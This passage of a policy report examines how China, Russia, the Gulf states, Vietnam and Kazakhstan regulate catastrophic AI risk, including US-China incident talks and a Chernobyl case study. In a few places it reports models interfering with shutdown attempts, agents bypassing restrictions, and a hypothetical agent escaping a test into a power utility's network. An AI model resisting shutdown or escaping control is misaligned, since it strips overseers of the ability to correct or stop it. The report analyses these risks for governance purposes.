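Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than the government. Yi Zeng, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) safe enough to rule out catastrophe. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) describes both examples. It is a memo from the Machine Intelligence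 Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. Both examples predate Amodei's essay, so they are not replies to it, but they show that a prominent Chinese scientist can publicly support a pause.

Other scholars propose more modest steps. Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* for practical cooperation alongside competition. AI Safety in China summarises a similar argument that a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and that China and the United States should start with narrow subjects, such as testing methods, joint exercises and warnings about incidents.

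These replies mostly reject the slowdown but accept that the risk is real. Those positions are consistent if a government thinks its rival's offer is a trick, or that engineers and regulators can contain the danger without slowing down. Chinese officials and newspapers have given both reasons. Confidence that engineers can contain the danger is harder to justify now that China's own standards committee has reported, in Framework 3.0, that some models interfered with attempts to shut them down.

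### The talks with Washington

China and the United States had already held a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as setting up a forum for talks more than producing results. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after Trump succeeded Biden.

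Xi and President Donald Trump revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. China announced on 19 May that they had agreed to a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no matching statement at first. The first session took place in September during trade negotiations in the United States, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the session.

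Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their accounts differ mainly in what they call the dialogue. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House, in a fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and claims that both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though China's English text uses only the older term.

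The difference probably matters little in practice, because Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. A bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to count and what each side would have to tell the other.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese company and enters an American power utility's computers, and the company's engineers notice first. They would have to tell a regulator, who would have to decide that the event should be reported and pass it to whoever runs the Chinese end of the channel. That person would then have to convince Washington that China was not attacking it. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who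 finds it unclear how either government would give the other that assurance. The channel would also be useless if the company hid the escape to protect its product.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren base their suggested model for AI talks on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They think such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something practical from attending.

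On 10 November Bessent outlined an agenda for the next round, which included testing advanced models before release, preserving human control and reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the channel was working yet.

Six days later the United States announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump and Xi met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The meeting produced no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as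 trade, tech disputes linger* says the two sides had agreed in principle to explore the incident mechanism, but its scope was still unclear.

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported afterwards that the governments had confirmed another round for 27 November. The dispute over chips had therefore not ended the talks. But the AI talks remain part of the trade negotiations, and the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, the AI talks could easily end too.

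### The Chinese agencies that would have to take part

On 8 October a reporter asked the foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet, and its spokeswoman told him to ask the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. The ministry does not run the talks. He Lifeng oversees trade negotiations with the United States, but he does not command the internet regulator, the security services or the army, all of which have a stake in AI.

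Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". The power to stop a frontier model's release belongs to bodies that cannot test the model, and not to the people who know how.

| Chinese body | Authority | Ability to evaluate frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Public AI services, online content and data security | Reviews filings with help from technical bodies |
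| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Can draw on CAICT, its think tank |
| State planning agency | Investment and data centres | Not mainly a technical agency |
| Foreign ministry | International negotiations | None of its own; relies on outside experts |
| State security and police ministries | Intelligence, cybercrime and critical infrastructure | Strong in cybersecurity, which is only part of the job |
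| Armed forces | Military use of AI | Track commercial breakthroughs through their own groups |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | No regulatory power | Among the strongest in China |

CnAISDA would have to leave any testing to its members. One of them, the Beijing Academy, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would make its participation awkward. China's evaluators also seem to have no arrangement with the police ministry for testing models under classified conditions.

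The divided responsibilities resemble the fragmented authoritarianism that Lieberthal and Oksenberg described, and Xi may have preserved them on purpose. Asia Society argues that he has balanced responsibility for AI among senior leaders instead of giving it to one of them. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, sits above the CAC, so a warning from the CAC could reach Xi more quickly than one from an evaluator at the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

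The American government has the same gap. Its best evaluators work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a release. The White House forced out a new head of CAISI after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June 2026, officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

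Asia Society considers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons the most promising early subject for talks between the US and China, because neither government wants third parties to have such weapons. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since 2024, so at least one side already has experience with this kind of work. Cyberattacks would be harder to discuss, because Washington accuses Beijing of carrying them out.

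### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China favors a global body that it helps to run over a slowdown led by American companies. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The organization's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

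Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South and promised 5,000 AI training places over five years. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative. But China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), citing the Chinese magazine Caixin, describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. Such an attempt would be hard to reconcile with the foreign ministry's wish for the UN to take the lead.

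The membership limits what the organisation can do about catastrophic risk. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, an article on a popular motoring site, gives the full list of founders, which includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. The United States, Britain and EU members are absent. The organisation could help poorer countries write rules and train officials, but it cannot bind American developers. It could in principle restrain Chinese developers, though the Chinese government has given no sign of wanting that.

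In November, after the United States signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, China's foreign ministry made the same complaint about exclusion. It objected to dividing the field by ideology and to "closed, exclusive" small circles, China News Service reported.

### Military AI

China says publicly that humans must stay in control of military AI. In 2023 its ambassador told the UN Security Council that countries must prevent "autonomous machine killing" and make sure people can press a stop button at critical moments. The agreement with Biden applied this principle to nuclear weapons.

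Trump and Xi may have extended the nuclear understanding. According to the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that AI must not carry out major military operations by itself and that a human must take part in every military decision involving AI. If China confirmed this, it would go well beyond the earlier understanding. But the Chinese list of September's results mentions only a planned memorandum between the armed forces on communicating in a crisis.

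Either way, the promise would be very hard to check. Satellites that can photograph a missile silo cannot show whether an officer chose a target or merely approved a computer's choice. China's armed forces also have a strong interest in using AI. Since 2018 they have had rapid response groups that monitor commercial breakthroughs and connect them to military users. These groups have kept operating despite recent purges, according to Asia Society.

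### How rivalry affects the motive to regulate

The argument that rivalry discourages regulation applies to any state that fears falling behind. A country that slows down alone loses ground to its rival and is still exposed to an accident in the country that continues. If both governments think this way, both continue, even when each would prefer that both slowed down.

An invented example shows how much the size of the danger matters. Suppose a government values being ahead of its rival at 10 points and being behind at −10, and an AI disaster would hurt both countries equally. The last two columns give the government's expected result, which is the points for its position, minus the chance of disaster times the harm it would cause.

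| Choices | Chance of disaster | Position | Result if a disaster costs 100 | Result if a disaster costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 10% | 0 | −10 | −50 |
| It continues, its rival slows | 7% | +10 | +3 | −25 |
| It slows, its rival continues | 7% | −10 | −17 | −45 |
| Both slow | 3% | 0 | −3 | −15 |

If a disaster would mean a loss of 100, the government does better by continuing AI development whether or not its rival slows, although both would be better off if both slowed. If the loss would be 500, the government does better by slowing even if its rival continues. Rivalry therefore weakens the motive to regulate without removing it, and leaders who sincerely believe the danger is large enough should act alone. Neither Beijing nor Washington has done so, which suggests that neither government's leaders hold that belief strongly.

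Washington's conduct supports the view that this failing is not unique to authoritarian states. American researchers warned openly of the danger, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. But Trump compared such concerns to a "global warming scam", said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and declared, "Whoever wins AI, wins!" On 26 September, the day after the agreement with Xi, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported.

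US federal measures since June have been mostly voluntary. An executive order that month encourages developers to give security agencies up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. China's filing process controls releases more tightly on paper, though mostly to police content.

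The United States and China differ more in what happens outside the central government. American executives called for restraint against the president's wishes, a researcher who had left Anthropic warned the public, and California and New York passed binding laws. Warnings from Chinese scientists have entered official documents, but nobody in China is as free to press the leadership in public. Public pressure in the United States had not produced a binding federal limit by November, though it does make the danger harder for politicians to ignore.

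China has also sometimes put other goals ahead of competition. In 2023, Beijing accepted delays to commercial chatbot launches because it cared about what the chatbots would say. It has not accepted similar delays to reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and that difference is better evidence of its priorities than official speeches are.

### Seeking cooperation or time to catch up

MIRI argues in a memo that China is willing to cooperate. The memo collects Chinese statements from 2017 onwards, including Premier Li Qiang's call in 2025 for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". China also signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which described many AI risks as international. The consistency of these statements is evidence of willingness, since they come from different officials over several years and began before the current American debate. But China gave up very little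 by making them, and no official statement includes an offer to slow a Chinese developer.

The opposing reading is that China wants talks to gain time and technology. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports on a White House memo in which Trump's science adviser accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Chinese researchers have argued that a proper safety assessment requires access to the model. They are right about the science, but officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for American secrets. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators suspect in turn that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead.

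In September, Chinese state media attacked a proposal for the leading American companies to slow down. This is hard to explain if China only wanted time to catch up, because a slowdown would have given it that time. The outlets may have expected the proposal to come with tighter limits on chips, in which case China would have lost more than it gained. The attack is therefore stronger evidence of distrust than of China's ultimate aim. A government that is behind may both sincerely fear accidents and want to catch up.

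The incident channel could provide better evidence of China's intentions than more speeches. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control and Beijing told Washington before outsiders found out, China would be accepting embarrassment without getting any technology in return. If Beijing instead used the talks to seek access to American models while refusing to share test results for Chinese models, Washington's suspicion would look justified.

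## Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

China's approach is only partly typical of authoritarian states. Like China, Russia checks AI models against official values, but its new AI law puts safety duties only on developers that seek a privileged status. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have relied mostly on voluntary principles. None of the three is known to have a binding rule aimed at loss of control over AI or at AI that could help someone kill on a large scale. G42, an Emirati company that depends on American chips, has the most developed policy on catastrophic risk in the three countries.

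### Russia's strategy and the foreign "button"

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's national AI strategy in October 2019, in a decree that CSET translated as *On the Development of Artificial Intelligence in the Russian Federation* (2019). The strategy described "strong" AI, which could handle varied tasks and adapt as a person does, as a difficult scientific problem. It attributed the possible bad consequences of solving this problem to social and technological change, not to a system escaping control. According to DataGuidance's *Russia*, a February 2024 decree revised the strategy and added formal definitions of strong AI and large generative models. Russia has not used the definition of strong AI to limit what developers may build.

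On 26 November 2026 Putin proposed revising the strategy again to extend it to 2036. He was speaking at AI Journey, a conference run by Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that develops the GigaChat model. His main worry was dependence on foreigners. According to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, he warned that someone abroad could press a "button" and make everything stop working, or could covertly use software for their own ends. He said the first had already happened to Russia, and many Western technology suppliers did leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

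Putin also warned that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of people. His concern about models from abroad resembles China's concern with content security, though Beijing worries mostly about what Chinese models might output.

Putin has become less dramatic about the risk of falling behind in AI. In 2017 he told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He now says that even the newest generation of AI does not guarantee superiority, and that a country gains more by spreading the technology through its economy. This view is reasonable, and it also suits Russia, which has no developer near the frontier.

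Putin came closest to discussing loss of control when he spoke about AI agents. He called them "increasingly intelligent and cunning" and said they were bypassing restrictions, or trying to, according to TASS's *AI boundaries without human oversight must be clearly defined*. He wants the law to specify which steps an agent may not take without human involvement. China's standards committee had described the same behaviour ten weeks earlier.

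The remedies Putin proposed were much milder than his warning. RIA Novosti Crimea (2026) reports that he wants developers and service providers to insure themselves against mistakes by AI agents. He also asked digital platforms, banks and business associations to agree on rules and bring them to the government. Insurance suits mistakes such as booking the wrong shipment, but it pays out after the damage, and no insurer could cover a disaster that killed thousands of people. In the same speech, Putin opposed "excessive bans" and said it was impossible to block technologies.

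A presidential commission will prepare Russia's revised AI strategy, according to Эксперт's *Владимир Путин предложил обновить стратегию развития ИИ до 2036 года*. Business Magazine's *Putin Signs Decree Establishing Commission on AI Technology Development* (2026) reports that Putin created the commission in February 2026 to improve policy on developing AI and introducing it into the economy and public administration. The commission could still add a section on severe risks to the strategy, but its job is to promote AI.

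### An early warning in the 2021 ethics code

Russian companies had written about more extreme dangers five years before that speech. In October 2021 Sberbank, the internet company Yandex and other organisations signed an AI ethics code under the AI Alliance, an industry association. Its clause on recursive self-improvement advises signatories to work together to identify ways strong AI might be built and to prevent the threats it could pose, and says the state should control the use of such AI.

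Russia put this danger in writing almost three years before TC260 published its first framework. But the code is voluntary and covers only civilian AI, and the clause doesn't specify what tests developers should run or what results should make them stop. Russian lawmakers did not make the clause a legal requirement when they wrote a binding law in 2026.

### How a bill to regulate AI became a law to support it

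Earlier Russian drafts were stricter. In April 2025, members of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, were discussing a bill that would have banned AI systems with an "unacceptable level of risk" and made developers liable for harm, according to www1.ru's *Technology Development or Security?* (2025). According to the law firm KKMP, the digital ministry published a different draft, on the foundations of AI regulation, on 18 March 2026 and took comments until 15 April.

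By June the ministry's draft no longer required labels for AI-generated content, and www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reported that later regulations would deal with liability. The Duma passed the bill on 8 July under a new title, "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technology". Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the provisions that were removed, including a ban on cross-border AI services and a category of "trusted models". Part of the pressure for changes came from a presidential council of legal experts, which found that some provisions contradicted the Civil Code. Putin signed the law in late July, and its main provisions took effect on 1 September.

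The law has only 13 articles and applies to general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) gives YandexGPT, GigaChat, ChatGPT and DeepSeek as examples. The parameter threshold in China's draft export controls is 2,000 times higher. Russia's threshold separates general-purpose models from small specialised ones but does not identify dangerous models.

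The law then creates two privileged classes of model. A model is "sovereign" if a Russian company developed it itself and can reproduce the whole process, including training. A "national" model can include foreign components if they have an open-source licence. Both must process users' requests in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Their developers can get state support and easier access to training data. The government can also reserve some uses, such as state information systems, for these models.

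Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that only developers of sovereign and national models have safety duties. From 1 March 2027, they must take measures to secure the model, write rules for operating it and keep enough documentation to assess whether it is safe to use. The law doesn't specify the security measures.

Suppose a Moscow company trains a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. The company must protect the model and document its limits only if it applies for national status. A developer with something to hide can therefore avoid scrutiny by selling its model privately and giving up the subsidy. China's filing system is much harder to avoid, because a company cannot legally offer a general chatbot to the Chinese public without filing.

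Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko defended the values check by saying it was important to give Russian AI "its own color", according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). The political aim is similar to China's, but Russia has less power over the models its citizens use. The law does not ban foreign models, and Russian firms often build on Alibaba's Qwen or on DeepSeek. Models built this way can still qualify as national. A national model could therefore carry flaws or values from a Chinese laboratory, and Beijing could restrict future versions of the Chinese models under the export controls it proposed in October.

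### Russia and autonomous weapons

Russia has been most consistent in resisting limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. At the UN, its diplomats have argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient without a new treaty. In November 2023, a General Assembly committee voted 164 to 5 for a resolution on the urgent need to deal with such weapons. Russia voted against it, and China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE were among the eight states that abstained. Only Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed a similar resolution in the full Assembly in December 2024.

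In his November 2026 speech, Putin acknowledged that AI could do harm in the military sphere and multiply people's mistakes or malice, Interfax reports. Moscow is willing to discuss human approval for AI agents that sign contracts, but it has refused a binding international rule on autonomous weapons, the systems whose mistakes are most likely to kill someone. A treaty would limit weapons that Russia wants for its war in Ukraine, where both sides use drones that increasingly steer themselves.

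### The Emirati strategy and the Seoul commitments

The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI in 2017, and its national strategy aims to make the country a world leader in AI by 2031. The strategy is mainly a plan for economic growth and better public services. In 2024 the government added a charter of twelve principles, including safety, privacy, human oversight and "peaceful coexistence" with AI. The charter has no penalties and gives developers no guidance on what to do with a model that could help someone make a weapon. At the end of 2025 the country still had no general AI law.

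Two Emirati organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising more than their own government required. They were G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre that develops the Falcon models. Each of the sixteen signatories promised to publish a policy on severe risks, including the point at which a risk would be intolerable.

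Only G42 is known to have kept the promise. It was the only company based in an authoritarian state on METR's December 2025 list of companies with a published frontier safety policy. The institute was not on the list, although it publishes the weights of its Falcon models. Falcon is well behind the frontier, which reduces the danger, but the promise still applies.

### What G42's framework contains

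G42 (2025) released its Frontier AI Safety Framework on 6 February 2025, a few days before the AI summit in Paris. The company first analyses a model's risks, with advice from outside safety experts. If the model reaches a capability threshold, G42 must protect it better against theft and against misuse by customers.

G42 sorts its protections for AI models into four levels. A model at Level 1 poses no significant security risk, and the company may consider releasing it openly. Level 2 adds access controls and red teaming. At Level 3, the company encrypts the model and requires several people to approve access, so that no employee can copy the weights alone. Level 4 requires the strongest measures available. Linking open release to the lowest level is sensible, and no Chinese rule does so.

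The first version of G42's AI safety framework sets thresholds only for biological threats and offensive cybersecurity, so it is a policy on misuse. It leaves autonomous operation for a possible later edition. An agent that deceived its testers might not trigger any of the framework's precautions unless it also had dangerous biological or hacking skills. Press accounts give the impression that the framework does cover loss of control. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework* (2025) lists autonomous operations, along with biological risks and cybersecurity, among the subjects of the company's risk analysis.

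G42's Frontier AI Governance Board checks compliance and handles incidents. Aletihad, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, names four members: the chief responsible AI officer, the head of technology risk, the general counsel and the head of responsible AI. All four are G42 executives, so they would have to tell their employer to hold back a product. G42 also promised annual external reviews and a public report on its safety work. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), published that October, has a section on the framework, so G42 has kept at least the promise to report.

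### What American chip conditions have changed

G42 needs American chips, and the United States has used that need to influence the company. In October 2023 it extended its licensing requirements for advanced chip exports to cover the Gulf, partly because it feared the chips would reach China. G42 then sold its stakes in Chinese companies and agreed to remove Chinese equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a binding agreement on security and the responsible development of AI, with assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

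G42 signed the Seoul commitments a month later. The timing suggests that it wanted to resemble American laboratories because it had to reassure the US government, though it may have had other reasons to sign. Chinese developers have little to gain from such reassurance, because the United States would restrict their access to chips anyway.

In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. A month later, METR's list of companies with a frontier safety policy included G42 but not Humain. Humain was only seven months old, which limits the comparison, but it had been approved for the same number of chips without such a policy.

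The conditions were mainly meant to keep chips away from China. They may also reduce catastrophic risk indirectly, since securing a data centre against theft also protects the model weights stored there. But security measures do not show whether a model can help a novice grow a pathogen. Washington could require Gulf developers to test for this as a condition of future licences, but it has not been willing to make such tests compulsory for American companies either.

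### Saudi Arabia's principles and its state company

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) published seven AI ethics principles in 2023, including fairness, privacy, reliability and safety, and accountability. It also sorts AI systems by risk, up to an "unacceptable" class for uses that threaten people's safety or rights. Organisations follow the principles voluntarily and can earn badges for doing so. SDAIA has since issued guidelines on generative AI, which cover familiar problems such as data leaks, false information and deepfakes.

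Saudi Arabia's main binding rule in this area is its personal data law, which the authorities have enforced since September 2024. It limits how developers may use people's records, but it does not address the risks of a model that has learned virology from published papers. In 2025 the government also proposed a "Global AI Hub" law, which would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi Arabia under their own countries' laws. The proposal is meant to attract data centres, and the risk it addresses is that investors might go elsewhere.

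Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 and chairs it. The company belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, builds data centres and develops ALLaM, an Arabic language model. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) also reports to the crown prince, in his role as prime minister. If SDAIA's staff found a serious fault in a Humain model, they would have to report it to the chairman of the company that made it. He could have the model stopped immediately, but the fault would also embarrass him more than anyone else.

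### Vietnam and Kazakhstan

Smaller authoritarian states have passed broader AI laws than Russia's. Vietnam, a one-party state, adopted its law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. Most existing systems have until March 2027 to comply, and those in health, education and finance have until September 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026).

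LuatVietnam's English text of the *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025) contains several provisions that could help with severe risks. Article 4 calls for people to remain able to control and intervene in all of an AI system's decisions, and Article 7 forbids anyone to disable the mechanisms for doing so. Article 12 requires developers and providers to urgently fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and to notify the authorities. The definition of a serious incident includes events that are "likely" to cause significant damage, so some near misses count.

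These duties suit a hospital's diagnostic system better than a frontier model. Providers classify their own systems as low, medium or high risk before putting them into service. A model that could help make a biological weapon would meet the definition of high risk, because it could cause significant damage to life. But the law doesn't require providers to test for that ability, and a provider that hadn't tested for it could choose a lower class in good faith. Officials can demand an explanation of how a system works, but not its source code or parameters. The law also exempts AI used exclusively for defence and security.

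*NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (VietnamPlus, 2025) reports that Vietnamese lawmakers drew on the EU and South Korea for their safeguards and on Japan for ways to promote the industry. They left out the EU AI Act's special duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which include assessing systemic risks. Vietnam's law mentions general-purpose models only as something for the state to fund and develop.

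Kazakhstan's president signed a comparable law on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026, according to PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"*. The law sets requirements for safety, transparency and accountability, and it bans practices such as manipulation and social scoring, much as the EU does. The version before the lower house in September 2025 defined AI as able to match or exceed the results of human thought. The law is not known to impose any special duty on systems that exceed human results.

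### Why the states differ

| State | Main AI rules | Dangers they stress | Provision on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2026 law, with duties for sovereign and national models from March 2027 | Foreign dependence, foreign values, cyberattacks | A clause on strong AI in the voluntary 2021 code |
| UAE | Voluntary charter of 2024 | Bias, privacy, loss of human oversight | G42's own thresholds for biology and hacking |
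| Saudi Arabia | Voluntary principles; binding data law | Privacy, false content, unfairness | None known |
| Vietnam | Binding law since March 2026 | Deception, unsafe systems in essential services | General duties on human control and serious incidents |
| Kazakhstan | Binding law since January 2026 | Manipulation, misuse of data | None known |

Closeness to the frontier explains some of the differences in the table. Chinese officials can read test results for Chinese models that hack or evade restrictions, and they have written three editions of a framework about such risks. Officials in Riyadh or Astana have no domestic models of that kind, so foreign dependence looks more urgent to them. They can reasonably worry less about accidents during development, which will probably happen elsewhere, but misuse is still a risk for them because anyone in Kazakhstan can download a Chinese open-weight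 model. Closeness to the frontier also doesn't explain why G42 published a frontier safety policy before any leading Chinese company was known to have one.

G42's need for American chips and partners better explains its safety policy. The company had to convince a foreign audience, and a safety policy was an easy way to do it. But foreign pressure produces only what the foreign government asks for. Western sanctions leave Russia no prospect of buying such chips legally, so its dependence on foreign technology has led the government to concentrate on replacing it. A Russian developer that adopted an American-style safety policy would gain nothing from Washington.

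State ownership affects how rulers use their power over AI developers. China's leading developers are mostly private, so the state governs them through written rules that outsiders can read. The Saudi state owns Humain and can give it orders directly. In Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed chairs G42 and is also the UAE's national security adviser. A warning from G42's engineers would pass through few people before reaching him, which is an advantage if he is willing to hear it. But as with the Soviet Union's nuclear reactors, no separate regulator has a reason to look for faults, and the state would expose its own failure by publishing one.

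## The Soviet Union: Chernobyl and secret biological weapons

The Soviet state designed, ran and inspected its own nuclear reactors. On 26 April 1986, one of them exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, seconds after an operator pressed an emergency shutdown button. The reactor's designers had known for more than two years that pressing the button could increase the reactor's power, but the state had not told the staff. Seven years earlier, anthrax that the state itself had produced escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

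### A reactor that sped up when its water boiled

Chernobyl's reactors were a Soviet design called the RBMK. As in any reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split releases heat and more neutrons. In an RBMK, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split other atoms. Water flows past the fuel, carries away the heat and boils into steam for the turbines. It also absorbs some of the neutrons.

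Steam is much less dense than water, so it absorbs fewer neutrons. When more of the water boiled, more neutrons were left to split atoms, the power rose, and the extra heat boiled still more water. Physicists call this effect a positive void coefficient, because they call steam bubbles "voids". In most Western power reactors, the water slows the neutrons, so the reaction weakens when the water boils away.

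The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear organisation, twice asked its safety advisers to explain the accident. Their second report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), is usually called INSAG-7 and includes the findings of a 1991 Soviet commission chaired by the engineer N. A. Shteynberg.

Physicists measure changes in a chain reaction in units of beta, the small share of neutrons that appear after a delay. Once an increase exceeds one beta, the power can multiply in less than a second, too fast for anyone to respond. The RBMK's designers had calculated that a complete loss of water would add about two beta at first and then shut the reaction down. The Shteynberg commission cited calculations from 1980 onwards that gave an increase of five beta and no shutdown.

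The second flaw was in the control rods. Operators slowed the reaction by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core from above. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below them to keep water from filling the channel when the rod was up. When a rod was fully raised, its graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed that water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up before the absorbing part of the rod arrived. A rod took 18 seconds to descend fully.

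This was most dangerous when nearly all the rods were up. The rules required operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the operators thought this rule was meant to spread the power evenly. The commission reported that with the equivalent of only seven rods in the core, an emergency shutdown would speed up the reaction for the first eight seconds. No alarm warned operators when the number of rods was low. The computer that calculated the number took 10 to 15 minutes and was about 50 metres from the control desk.

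On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. The plan called for the reactor to produce 700 megawatts of heat. Its power fell to 30 megawatts, and the staff could raise it only to 200, but they went ahead with almost all the control rods withdrawn. A timeline in Nuclear Engineering International shows that the operator pressed the emergency shutdown button at 01:23:40. Alarms for rapidly rising power followed three seconds later, and by 01:24 the log recorded "severe shocks" and control rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

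Experts still disagree about what started the surge. The IAEA's advisers thought that steam formed as the pumps slowed probably contributed, but that the rods were probably decisive. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, objected in Nuclear Engineering International that the automatic controls had compensated for the slowing pumps and that the power had not risen. He had an obvious interest in blaming the rods. The dispute matters little for judging the Soviet state, because the designers knew about both hazards before the accident.

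### The warnings that never reached the control room

On 30 November 1975 the first RBMK, at the Leningrad plant, had an accident that released radioactivity. Officials attributed it to a manufacturing defect in one fuel channel. But in 1976 a commission at the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was responsible for the reactor's design, called for urgent work on the shutdown system and the effect of steam. The commission evidently understood that the design was at fault. Fifteen years later the Shteynberg commission found that nobody had carried out the recommendations. The people who ran the other RBMKs never learned the real cause of the accident.

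Engineers discovered the rod flaw in late 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and Unit 4 at Chernobyl, the reactor that later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific supervisor, warned that the effect was extremely dangerous and proposed redesigning the rods. In 1984 the chief designer told every RBMK plant that he intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. He never imposed the limit, and the IAEA's advisers concluded that "apparently the matter was forgotten".

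So the secrecy was only partial. A letter about the rods went to the plants, but nobody changed the operating rules or explained the danger to the shift staff, who had "no idea" that a low number of rods could disable the shutdown system. The experts knew, but the information did not travel down to the operators or across to other plants. This differs from the usual account of the dictator's dilemma, in which fearful subordinates hide bad news from the ruler.

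One cause was a lack of independent oversight. Until 1984, the nuclear safety committee was a division of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Officials approved the design even though it broke Soviet safety regulations in at least nine places and the designers had left out the required list of violations.

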